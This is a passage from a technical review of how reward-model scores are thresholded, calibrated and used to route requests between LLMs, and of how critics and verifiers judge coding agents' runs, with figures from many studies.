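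The best of mini-N in-loop method generates drafts in small batches. After each batch, the system compares the highest score so far with a threshold. If the score passes, it returns that draft. Otherwise it generates another batch, until it reaches its limit. If no draft has passed by then, it can return the best one anyway, refuse to answer or call in a person.

For speed, the threshold stays at zero. For reliability, it rises with the number of drafts, so that a larger batch doesn't make a false acceptance more likely. To set these thresholds, Rho and Lee collect scores on hard prompts, where fewer than 5% of drafts appear acceptable. If F(s) is the share of those scores at or below s, the threshold t for N drafts satisfies

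F(t)^N = F(0)

Suppose 97% of drafts for hard prompts score below zero, so a single draft has a 3% chance of passing a threshold of zero. To give the best of 16 drafts the same 3% chance, the threshold must exceed 99.8% of scores, because 0.998 to the 16th power is about 0.97. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for four drafts to 0.75 for 32. However, Rho and Lee use the reward model itself to identify hard prompts, so this procedure won't detect whether the model consistently overrates some kind of bad answer.

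Compared with ordinary best-of-32 with a cut-off of zero, two batches of 16 with a rising threshold cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. But the system also blocked 548 acceptable answers instead of 74, so the share that passed fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. With the threshold fixed at zero, the average time fell by more than 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, while false acceptances rose slightly to 225.

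These figures come from a very simple task. A model with 270 million parameters continued IMDB film reviews, and an answer counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier found it more positive than not. The annotators were simulated by adding random noise to the classifier's scores, using exactly the choice formula that the reward model assumes. Rejection also had the same score on every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can learn standards that vary between prompts.

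### Learning from ratings

Training a reward model to predict ratings can also anchor its score, because adding c(x) would make its predictions wrong and raise the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 answers with different losses, then used each to select 30% of a pool of HelpSteer answers. People rated the answers selected by the model trained on ratings 0.18 points higher than those selected by the Bradley-Terry model. The two models were much closer at ranking answers to the same prompt, where the ratings model ordered 68.1% of pairs correctly and the Bradley-Terry model 66.8%.

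An ordinal reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one with ratings from 1 to 9. It uses the language model's own next-token probabilities for "1" through "9", so it needs no extra layer. The model can still learn from preference pairs, because the rating probabilities for two answers give the chance that one is rated higher than the other.

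The score is the average rating, but the full distribution of ratings contains more information. Suppose one answer is certain to get a 5, while another has equal chances of a 1 and a 9. Both average 5, but only the second could get a rating of at least 7, with a 50% chance. An operator who wants only clearly good answers can require a minimum chance of such a rating.

Preferences alone still don't fix the scale well, because ratings of 8 and 6 fit a preference as well as ratings of 4 and 2. The team therefore labelled training answers as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to rate them 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. This improved calibration on RewardBench, a set of reward-model tests. If a model is well calibrated, answers it rates as 70% likely to be acceptable are acceptable about 70% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was 26.7% for the original language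 model, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% after adding the labels.

Experts also picked 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly bad ones. The model trained with labels generally scored the good answers between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. This is encouraging, but the test left out borderline answers, where a cut-off matters most. Many of the training labels came from an AI system with only simple human correction, and the researchers suspect that they contain errors.

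### Fitting a calibration curve

An operator can also convert the reward model's scores into probabilities without changing the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists whether a response is safe to display among the decisions that need a fast, well-calibrated answer.

To fit a calibration curve, the operator collects outputs from the running system, has people mark each one acceptable or not, and fits a formula such as

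P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × score)))

If the best fit is a = −2 and b = 0.2, a score of 10 means a 50% chance that the answer is acceptable, and a score of 20 means 88%. The labelled outputs should be the ones the system would return. For best-of-16, these are the winning drafts, because picking the highest score also favours drafts the scorer has overrated.

A calibration curve can be right on average but wrong for every kind of request. Suppose half of all requests are for recipes and half are about tax. At a score of 10, 90% of the recipes are acceptable but only 50% of the tax answers are. A single curve gives both a 70% chance. It also can't reorder answers, so it can't correct for shifts in scores between prompts. Separate curves for recipes and tax would fix the error in this example, but each needs its own labelled outputs.

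Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried a more detailed correction. They predicted each answer's human rating from its score and the average score of 12 other answers to the same prompt, fitting the formula on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. Compared with using raw scores, the correction changed the average rating of the kept answers by between −0.011 and +0.018 points, which is no clear improvement. The test only compared which answers each method kept, so the correction may still have made the predicted ratings more accurate.

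Calibration can make a threshold more consistent across datasets. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) studies a system that searches for evidence and answers once its answerability score crosses a threshold. The median raw score differed by up to 0.352 between datasets, and calibration reduced this spread to 0.048. These were not reward-model scores, and similar medians don't guarantee similar accuracy at the threshold. An operator should recheck the curve when the prompts or the generator change.

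### Setting the cut-off from the costs of errors

Once a system has a reliable probability p that an answer is acceptable, the cut-off follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let W be the cost of releasing a bad answer and R the cost of withholding an acceptable one. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and withholding it has an expected cost of p × R. Releasing is cheaper when

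p > W / (W + R)

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) derives the equivalent rule, known as the Chow threshold, from the payoffs for right, wrong and withheld answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a withheld one earns 0 and a wrong one loses λ points, the cut-off is λ/(λ + 1).

The table shows the score that matches this cut-off for a reward model with an outside option, where that score is ln(W/R), and for the calibration curve with a = −2 and b = 0.2.

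| Cost of a wrong release relative to a needless refusal | Minimum probability | Outside-option score | Raw score on the example curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | −1.39 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.39 | 16.9 |
| 19 | 95% | 2.94 | 24.7 |

Rho and Lee's rule of accepting any positive score is therefore right only if accepting a bad answer is as harmful as rejecting an acceptable one. In their results, the rising threshold prevented 147 false acceptances compared with ordinary best-of-32, but blocked 474 more acceptable answers. It was worth using only if a false acceptance was more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a needless refusal.

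A refusal may be a serious problem if it leaves the user without an answer. It matters less when a person or a larger model can take over quickly, so the cut-off score should be higher in that case.

Some systems instead set the cut-off to withhold a chosen share of answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) does this for a model that can abandon its reasoning partway through. In the paper's theory, the model should stop when its true expected reward falls below the value of stopping, but a real system has only an estimate of that reward. A cut-off applied to the estimate matches the theoretical one only if the estimate is well calibrated. Fixing the share makes it easier to plan how many cases people will need to review, but it doesn't account for how serious errors are.

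The harm done by a mistake also differs between requests. If a wrong drug dose does 50 times as much harm as a needless refusal, the cut-off should be 98%. For a birthday poem, where a bad draft does little harm, 20% may be enough. An operator can set a separate cut-off for each type of request, but needs labelled examples of each type to check that its probabilities are accurate.

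## Can scores decide which model should answer?

Operators can often choose among models with very different prices, and scores can help them pay for an expensive model only when it improves the answer. A cascade scores a cheap model's answer and passes the prompt to a larger model if the score is too low. A router predicts from the prompt alone how well each model would answer, then sends the prompt to one of them. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, note that production systems often combine the two.

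A cascade scores a real answer, but it runs the small model on every prompt, and some users wait for two models in turn. A router avoids both problems, but it has to predict the quality of answers before any model has answered.

### Scoring the cheap answer first

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) described an early cascade of commercial language models. They trained DistilBERT, a language model much smaller than any in the cascade, to predict whether an answer was correct. An optimiser then chose which three of twelve models to call, in what order, and with what score cut-offs, to maximise accuracy within a budget.

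In one test, Chen and colleagues used the cascade to judge from financial headlines which way the gold price was moving. With a budget of a fifth of GPT-4's cost, the optimiser chose GPT-J, then J1-L, then GPT-4. The system kept GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, kept that answer if it scored above 0.37, and used GPT-4 for the rest. Compared with GPT-4 alone, this cut costs by 80% and raised accuracy by 1.5%. The cascade could beat GPT-4 because on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheaper model was right. Chen and colleagues also report savings of up to 98%, but *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a setting where the cascade only had to match the best single model.

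Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with answer keys, so any scorer mistakes would have lowered the accuracy they reported. But the headline task has only four possible answers, which makes scoring much easier than in open-ended conversation.

In *Efficient Hybrid Decoding for LLMs*, Adarsh, Jithin and Ditto (2024) have a small model propose each token and a reward model score it. If the score is below a threshold, a larger model in the cloud writes that token instead. They trained the reward model on pairs in which the "chosen" text came from the large model and the "rejected" text from the small one, rather than on human preferences. A high score therefore means that the text resembles the large model's writing, and the reward model can't learn from these pairs when the small model's answer is better.

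On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model alone got 50.7% right and the large one 77.8%. With a threshold of 1, the combined system got 66.5% right and called the large model for 56% of tokens. With a threshold of 4, it matched the large model but called it for 87% of tokens. Accuracy was measured against the benchmark's answers, not by the reward model. If answers are about equally long, giving the large model a random 56% of whole questions would yield about 65.9%, almost the same as the system got with a threshold of 1. On a set of programming problems, the lowest threshold gave 38.8% accuracy with 35% of tokens from the large model, while random assignment would give about 45%. The scores clearly beat random assignment only at high thresholds, where the large model was already generating most of the tokens.

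### When a cascade saves money

Let S be the cost of a small-model answer, J the cost of scoring it, L the cost of a large-model answer, and r the share of prompts that the system escalates. Every prompt incurs S and J, and a share r also incurs L, so the average cost is S + J + rL. Sending everything to the large model costs L. The cascade is cheaper when

S + J < (1 − r) × L

Suppose a large-model answer costs 2 cents, a small-model answer 0.2 cents and scoring 0.1 cents. If the system escalates 30% of prompts, the average cost is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 cents, a saving of 55%. At 60%, the saving falls to 25%. The system breaks even at 85%, and at 90% it costs 2.1 cents per prompt, more than using the large model alone. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) warns that this is a problem on complex tasks, where small models often fail and every failure triggers a large-model call. If the system sends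 uncertain cases to an LLM judge before escalating, the scoring cost has to include those calls too.

This condition doesn't account for quality. In this example, a cascade that never escalates would save 85% even if its answers were bad. A cascade's quality depends on whether one cut-off score works for every prompt, which raw Bradley-Terry scores don't guarantee.

### Predicting scores before generation

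Hasanaliyev and colleagues built a router from simple parts. They took 4,000 prompts, split evenly among chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, and had five open models answer each prompt 32 times. A reward model scored the answers, and the team averaged the scores for each prompt and model. For each model, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts this average from the prompt's embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content. They fitted the formulas on half the prompts and tested them on the other half.

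The router picks the model with the highest value of

predicted score − λ × cost

where λ sets how much score the operator will give up to save money. The study used each model's size as its cost. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has a predicted score of 3.0 and an 8-billion-parameter model 2.4. With λ = 0.01, the values are 2.30 and 2.32, so the router picks the small model.

The predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average scores with one reward model, depending on the answering model, and 22% to 45% with the other two. Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that average scores will be predictable at all, since it allows arbitrary shifts in scores between prompts, and those shifts could be unpredictable. The team speculates that reward models end up with a shared scale across prompts because they train on many prompts with few answers each.

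For routing, the formulas must also predict how models differ on the same prompt. A formula that only recognises hard prompts would give every model a low predicted score on those prompts and no reason to prefer one. The differences between predictions were about as good at forecasting which of two models would score higher as classifiers trained directly on such pairs. The team fitted every formula in the same way on the same prompts, so any shift common to all models also cancels in these differences.

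For the same cost, the router achieved higher scores than random assignment or any single model. With two of the three reward models, it also beat a baseline that knew each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. Adding a new model requires only one new formula. However, choosing by average score can favor a model that usually does worse. A model that scores 0 nine times in ten and 50 the tenth time averages 5, so the router would prefer it to a model that always scores 4, even though the first model would lose 90% of direct comparisons.

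### A router with a tolerance setting

Amazon offers a commercial version on Bedrock, its platform for running models from several companies. Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *IPR*, describe how it lets customers set a tolerance between 0 and 1. The system predicts a score for each model and calculates

cut-off = (1 − tolerance) × highest predicted score

It then uses the cheapest model whose predicted score reaches the cut-off. Suppose the predictions are 0.3 for Claude Haiku, 0.6 for Sonnet and 0.8 for Opus, listed from cheapest to most expensive. A tolerance of 0 selects Opus. A tolerance of 0.3 lowers the cut-off to 0.56, which selects Sonnet, and a tolerance of 0.7 lowers it to 0.24, which selects Haiku.

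This rule depends on where zero lies, unlike a simple comparison between models. If all three predictions were 1 point higher, a tolerance of 0.3 would give a cut-off of 1.26, and the rule would select Haiku, whose predicted score would be 1.3. The system uses scores between 0 and 1, but that range alone doesn't ensure that a score of zero means a worthless answer.

The training data covered about 1.5 million prompts, most of them from chat logs, with answers from every model in a family. A Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters scored the answers. On 5,642 test prompts for the Claude family, the router matched the average score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 43.9% lower cost by sending 54% of prompts to Haiku. A simpler classifier saved 42.5%, so predicting detailed scores helped only slightly at this setting. The gain was larger across all budgets, with the router getting 0.80 and the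 classifier 0.73 on a scale where random assignment gets about 0.5 and an ideal router approaches 1.

With no loss in average score, the router saved 25.5% on Amazon's Nova models but only 7.7% on Llama models. On prompts from two datasets it hadn't trained on, its result for Claude was 0.52 on the same scale, barely better than random. Feng and colleagues say in the preprint that the system has routed millions of requests, which shows that it is practical to run but not that users were satisfied with the answers.

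### Choosing the number of samples as well

Several answers from a small model can cost less than one from a large model. At the prices in *BEST-Route* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), five answers from Llama-3.1-8B cost about a fifth as much as one GPT-4o answer of the same length. The paper's router therefore chooses both a model and how many answers to sample from it.

For each combination of model and number of samples, such as three samples from Phi-3-mini, a 44-million-parameter network predicts the chance that the best sample will score at least as high as one GPT-4o answer. The operator sets a minimum chance, and the router selects the cheapest combination that meets it, or GPT-4o if none does. If the router requests several samples, a small reward model picks which one to return. The break-even condition for cascades doesn't apply because each prompt goes to only one model.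 The cost depends mainly on how many samples the router requests.

The researchers collected 10,000 prompts about general questions, coding and safety, and generated 20 answers to each from eight models. They created the training labels by scoring the answers with a larger reward model, armoRM. The results below are relative to always using GPT-4o, on 1,000 test prompts with at most five samples per prompt.

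| Cost saving | Fall in armoRM score, BEST-Route | Fall in armoRM score, simpler router | Fall in BLEU, BEST-Route | Fall in ROUGE, BEST-Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.21% | 1.17% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| 40% | 0.47% | 3.26% | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 60% | 0.80% | 5.08% | 18.1% | 22.0% |

The simpler router predicts which models can answer, picks the cheapest of them and takes one sample. Two other routers sent almost everything to GPT-4o and saved almost nothing. In the same tests, armoRM scores for cascades fell by 6.6% to 7.3% at a 60% cost saving. Those cascades escalated when five samples disagreed, so the comparison is weak evidence about cascades that use a reward model. On MT-Bench, a separate set of chat prompts, BEST-Route's score fell by 1.59% for the same saving.

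The main result is a 60% saving for a loss of under 1%, with the loss measured in armoRM scores. BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, fell by 18% and 22%. Both correspond poorly to human judgement, so these falls don't mean that users would be 20% less satisfied, but they do show that the size of the loss depends on the measure.

Percentage changes in a reward score are also hard to interpret. On armoRM's scale of −1 to 1, a fall from 0.125 to 0.124 is 0.8%. If the scale were shifted to run from 0 to 2, the same fall would be 0.09%. Ding and colleagues' own example shows that small differences can matter. Two answers to a question about fever scored 0.112 and 0.127, and only the second advised seeing a doctor if a high fever persists.

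### When one scorer both guides and grades

The table shows how each study measured the quality of its system.

| System | What guided the choice of model | How the study measured quality |
|---|---|---|
| FrugalGPT | A scorer trained on correct and incorrect answers | Answer keys |
| Token-by-token cascade | A reward model trained to recognise the large model's text | Standard benchmark measures |
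| Expected-reward router | Predictions of a reward model's scores | The same reward model |
| IPR | Predictions of a Skywork model's scores | The same Skywork model |
| BEST-Route | Predictions of armoRM comparisons | armoRM, with BLEU and ROUGE as extra checks |

If the same reward model guides the router and grades the results, its errors stay hidden. Suppose a large model's answer deserves an 8 and a small model's answer a 6, but the reward model overrates the small model's long, confident style by 2 points. Both answers score 8, so the router learns to use the small model because it is cheaper. The evaluation finds no loss, although users get a worse answer. The router will tend to favour the small model on the prompts where the reward model overrates it. Such an evaluation can show that a router predicts scores from prompts, but it shows little about user satisfaction.

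Two of these studies include other evidence. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested their method on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. It beat their other baselines and nearly matched one that was given each question's subject. But for this test they trained the router on correctness, without a reward model. The result therefore supports predicting performance from prompts, but it doesn't support using preference scores to do it.

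Feng and colleagues had people rate answers from nine models to 895 prompts. Claude 3 Haiku tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 53% of prompts, won on 11% and lost on 32%. Raters saw no loss from using Haiku on nearly two-thirds of prompts, which suggests that large savings are possible. However, these ratings compare whole models and don't show whether the router identified the 32% of prompts on which Sonnet won. A direct test would have people compare the router's answers with Sonnet's on a random sample of prompts, without knowing which was which.

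### A bad answer isn't always fixable

Even a perfect detector of bad answers wouldn't be a perfect guide to escalation, because the larger model may fail too. Three researchers at Cisco, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, ran Gemma models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters on 250 GSM8K problems. Their accuracy figures imply these outcomes:

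| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

The small model was wrong on 62.8% of problems, and the large model answered fewer than a third of those correctly. On another 8.8%, escalating to the large model would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A perfect router would get 57.2% right, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone.

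Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, prove which prompts to escalate when a system can afford only a fixed number of large-model calls. It should choose those with the highest value of

P(small model wrong, large model right) − P(small model right, large model wrong)

Suppose the small model has a 90% chance of failing on one prompt, but the large model would fix the error only 5% of the time and introduce a new one 2% of the time. The expected gain in accuracy from escalating is 3 percentage points. On another prompt, the small model has only a 40% chance of failing, but the large model would fix the error 30% of the time and introduce a new one 5% of the time, for a gain of 25 points. A system that first escalates the prompts where the small model is most likely to fail would choose the first prompt over the second. This order is wrong because replacing an escalated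 prompt with one that has a higher expected gain raises the system's expected accuracy.

The Cisco team tested signals from the small model's own output rather than reward models. The main signal was disagreement among ten of the model's answers, grouped by meaning, and the team also tested the model's confidence in its own tokens. It measured each signal by AUC, the chance that a random case that should be flagged gets a higher warning score than a random case that shouldn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GSM8K, disagreement had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting the small model's errors, but only 0.73 for detecting errors that the large model would fix.

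The researchers also compared the signal with an estimate of question difficulty. On a set of generated arithmetic problems, disagreement detected small-model errors with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. A rule that only counted digits and operations in the question got 0.84 and 0.83, so generating ten answers gave no clear advantage. On GSM8K, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution got only 0.65, compared with 0.87 for the signal. The signal's AUCs were similar on both benchmarks, but it clearly outperformed the difficulty estimate only on GSM8K.

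Routers that work from prompts also need to be compared with a plain difficulty estimate, such as prompt length. The team used results from similar past questions to predict whether the large model would succeed. The AUC was 0.91 on generated arithmetic, where the embeddings encoded difficulty almost perfectly, but 0.52 on GSM8K. Neither IPR nor BEST-Route was compared with a plain difficulty estimate.

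Generating ten answers can also cost more than it saves. The large model cost about 12 times as much as the small one, and the most accurate setting on GSM8K cost 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for always using the large model. With five answers, the cost fell to 11.6 and accuracy was 52.0%, still above the large model's 48.4%. A cascade with a reward model can avoid most of this cost because the reward model can score a single answer. The reward model may also catch errors that the small model repeats in every answer, which can't be found by checking whether the answers disagree.

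The AUCs from this study don't carry over to reward models, but reward models need the same checks. A reward model that scores only the small model's answer has no direct information about what the large model would write. Before building a cascade, an operator can run both models on a labelled sample of real prompts and count the four outcomes in the table above. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, both Gemma models were wrong on 72% of a small trial sample, and the small model was never right where the large one was wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues concluded that those questions needed a system that looks facts up, because a larger model mostly couldn't answer them either.

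## How are agents scored while they work?

An agent's output is a record of its actions, such as opening a file, running a command or clicking a link, and what the tool or web page returned after each one. A coding agent may take more than a hundred of these steps before it submits anything, so its work is judged late, and in ordinary use it is often never judged.

Even a clear pass-or-fail result reveals little about individual steps. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed runs. One reproduces the bug and finds the faulty module but never finishes, and the other browses unrelated files, yet both get a zero. A process reward model can score each step, but the system then has to combine the scores. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which covers data-analysis agents, gives the sum and the mean as the typical choices, and these can rank runs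 differently. Ten steps that score 0.6 each have a higher sum but a lower mean than four steps that score 0.9 each. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) avoids combining step scores by scoring the finished run as a whole against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria.

Records can also be too long for the scorer. In real use of the OpenHands coding agent, pieces of work average 38,000 tokens, and a tenth exceed 69,000. The OpenHands critic accepts up to 64,000 tokens and cuts any excess from the beginning, where the user's request is. The critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* keep the task description and the latest steps, and cut from the middle. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) excluded runs longer than 64,000 tokens from its data.

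A system can score a finished run, predict partway through whether a run will succeed, or give the agent advice as it works. Mistakes do different harm in each case. A wrong score on a finished run may make the system return the worse of two attempts. A wrong prediction of failure partway through can ruin a run that would have succeeded. Bad advice may do less harm, because the agent can ignore it.

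### A critic trained on production work

Wang and colleagues trained the OpenHands critic mainly on 37,855 real conversations between users and the agent. They divided each conversation into segments that start with a user's message and end when the agent declares the work finished. A request followed by two corrections makes three segments.

The labels came from two kinds of outcome. One was whether the project merged the pull request (a proposed code change) that the segment contributed to, which covered 6% of segments. The other was code survival, which covered only 4%. For the best version of the critic, a segment was a success only if every line survived.

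To train on the unlabelled segments too, the team had OpenAI's o3 model mark the 24 behavioural features in each one. Thirteen are agent faults, such as looping or skipping tests; nine describe the user's next message; and two concern infrastructure failures. o3 had no information about whether the code survived. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then learned to predict the features and the outcome together. It takes about 1.1 seconds per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

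The features predicted success much better on benchmarks than in real use. On SWE-bench, runs with an "incomplete implementation" passed the tests 21 percentage points less often than other runs, but in real use they succeeded 1 point more often. The clearest sign of failure in real use was a user asking the agent to undo its work. Those runs succeeded 13 points less often. Users' complaints had no detectable link with the outcome.

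The table compares critics trained in different ways. The first column of results shows how well they predict code survival in real use, and the others come from SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | AUC, real use | AUC, SWE-bench | Best-of-8 success | Attempts before accepting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.45 | 0.59 | 45.6% | 5.12 |
| Real use added, survival only | 0.65 | 0.62 | 63.6% | 1.76 |
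| Real use added, survival as a fraction, plus features | 0.51 | 0.62 | 45.6% | 4.80 |
| Real use added, full survival or not, plus features | 0.69 | 0.62 | 73.8% | 1.35 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% | 8 |

The critic trained only on benchmarks was no better than guessing at predicting what happened to code in real projects, with an AUC of 0.45 for code survival and 0.48 for merged pull requests. Passing a benchmark's tests is evidently different from writing code that people keep. The best critic reached 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable.

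Wang and colleagues also conclude that survival is a better training signal than merging, because the critics that learned the features reached an AUC of 0.69 with survival labels and 0.58 with merge labels. The evidence for this is thin, because the two AUCs are for predicting different outcomes and the gap almost disappears without the features (0.65 against 0.64).

The best-of-8 results cover only the 148 tasks, out of 500, on which some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed. A perfect selector would score 100% on these tasks, so the best critic achieved about 38% of the possible gain over random choice. The choice makes no difference on the other 352 tasks, so the improvement of 15.9 points shrinks to about 4.7 points over all 500.

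Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each produced four of the eight attempts. When the critic chose among four attempts by one model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Much of the larger gain across all eight attempts may therefore come from recognising which model's attempt to trust on a given task. Comparing the critic with a rule that always takes an attempt from the stronger model would help test this. The critic trained on survival alone generalised less well. It beat random choice by 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but did 8.1 points worse than random on Opus's, while the critic that also learned the features stayed above random on both.

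Three of the critics in the table have the same SWE-bench AUC, 0.62, but their best-of-8 results range from 45.6% to 73.8%. The results can differ this much because best-of-8 depends on how well a critic ranks attempts at the same prompt, while AUC mostly reflects how well its scores match outcomes across different prompts.

The team also tested a stopping rule. The agent makes one attempt at a time, up to eight, and the system accepts the first that scores above 0.5. With the best critic, this rule took 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than the limit, and beat random choice by 17.7 points. The size of that gain is weak evidence of the critic's quality, because the critic trained only on benchmarks also gained 12.9 points under this rule, despite choosing worse than chance among eight attempts. The two critics differed more clearly in how many attempts they needed.

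### A verifier that explains its verdict

The OpenHands critic returns numbers. SWE-Critix, Hu and Chong's verifier from October 2026, instead writes an analysis of the finished run and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent solved the problem. The analysis could help a person see what went wrong, but Hu and Chong have so far evaluated only the verdicts.

The verifier started as a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. Its training data came from a public collection of runs that one model had produced in OpenHands and that had been checked with unit tests. GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed run on the same problem and explained what made the difference. The verifier first learned to imitate these explanations on 10,390 runs. It then trained by reinforcement learning on the remaining runs, a much larger set, and received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched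 the unit tests and −1 otherwise.

On 43,445 test runs, the verifier's accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. Since 66% of the runs were successes, always answering "yes" would have matched the first-stage score. Accuracy after the second stage was about 12 points above that baseline.

| Source of the tasks | Always answering "yes" | SWE-Critix |
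|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 68% | 62% |
| SWE-rebench | 65% | 78% |
| SWE-smith | 66% | 82% |
| All | 66% | 78% |

On R2E-Gym, the trained verifier did worse than always answering "yes". Hu and Chong suggest it had too little training data from that source.

If a system released only the runs that SWE-Critix approved, 82% of them would be correct, up from 66% without a check. It would also block 15% of the correct runs and let through 36% of the failed ones. Hu and Chong compared SWE-Critix only with its own earlier stages, so it is unknown whether other verifiers would do better. They plan to test it against other verifiers and on runs from other agents.

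### Predicting the outcome partway through

Both of those scorers score only finished runs, so the agent must complete even the runs that fail. Yao and colleagues' Contextual Early Reward scores unfinished runs instead. The agent begins eight continuations of 20 steps each. A language model compares them, retrieves lessons from similar past tasks, and writes a rubric for this task at this stage. It scores all eight against the rubric, and the system drops any that score below the point they started from. The agent then begins eight new continuations from the best of those left. When the step budget runs out, the agent finishes only the leading run.

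The judge is the same model as the agent, with no extra training. GPT-5.6 Sol generated the lessons by analyzing cases where the judge's ranking had disagreed with test results. For each task, the team left out lessons drawn from that task, but at least half of the retrieved lessons came from the same code repository, which would not be possible for a new project.

The next table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved when each method chose among eight candidates.

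| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B | Tokens per task, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% | 3.2 million |
| OpenHands critic from 2025, best setting | 60.4% | 64.6% | 7.9 million |
| SWE-RM, trained on finished coding runs | 61.6% | 67.6% | 25.7 million |
| LLM judge with a rubric for each task, finished runs | 63.4% | 69.4% | 26.0 million |
| Early reward, 20 steps | 64.8% | 68.6% | 4.0 million |
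| Early reward, 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% | 9.1 million |
| Perfect choice among eight finished runs | 76.2% | 78.6% | 25.2 million |

With Nemotron, scoring runs after 20 steps beat the best scorer of finished runs and used about 15% as many tokens. With Qwen, it took 40 steps to beat that scorer and used about three-quarters as many tokens.

The comparison also favours the new method in one respect, because the other scorers chose among eight independent runs, while early reward decided which runs the agent extended. Early reward could therefore create better candidates as well as pick them, and the table doesn't separate these effects. Some of the "early" scores also came late. With Qwen, at least one of the eight candidates had finished within 60 steps on 483 of the 500 tasks. On tasks where every candidate was unfinished after 20 steps, early reward beat the rubric judge by 1.8 points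 with Nemotron and lost by 1.1 with Qwen.

The same team used early scores to train a smaller model. In that setting, the scores ranked a successful run above a failed one in only 60.9% of pairs. This signal is weak, but choosing among several candidates doesn't require a strong one, whereas deciding to stop a lone run does.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) explains why published predictors look better at predicting failure than they are. Studies often report AUCs of 0.85 to 0.94, but they pool runs from many tasks. On two of the paper's tasks, the same agent made ten attempts each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that ignores the run itself and gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful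 run, it orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Within either task, its AUC is 0.5.

In the benchmarks examined, more than 99.9% of the pairs behind a pooled AUC compare runs from different tasks or different models. Little of the predictors' apparent skill remained when only runs by the same model on the same task were compared. For one set of coding agents, the AUC on these narrower comparisons was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. For another agent, it stayed at about 0.50 throughout. Tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents in areas such as retail and telecoms, has the same structure. A predictor that used only the failure rate of the agent's other attempts at each task typically reached an AUC of about 0.86.

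Knowing that a task is hard helps if the system can pass the task to a person or a stronger model, but not if the same agent will simply start again, since the new attempt faces the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a task, a full run takes 100,000 tokens, and the current run has used 30,000. Finishing the run takes another 70,000 tokens. Fresh attempts would average 0.42 successes for the same 70,000 tokens, so restarting makes sense only if the current run's chance of success has fallen below about 42%. For a task that the agent solves 10% of the time, the threshold is 7%. A single cut-off of 30% would abandon typical runs on the harder task and replace them with attempts that are no more likely to succeed.

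Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and found that stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the predictor's AUC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Early predictors had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55. Spending more of the budget on tasks that looked solvable worked better than stopping runs.

In a study by Vasudev and colleagues, a critic predicted failure accurately but lowered the agent's success rate because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) tries to limit this damage by keeping the agent's edits when a coding run is restarted, so that a false alarm doesn't waste all the work.

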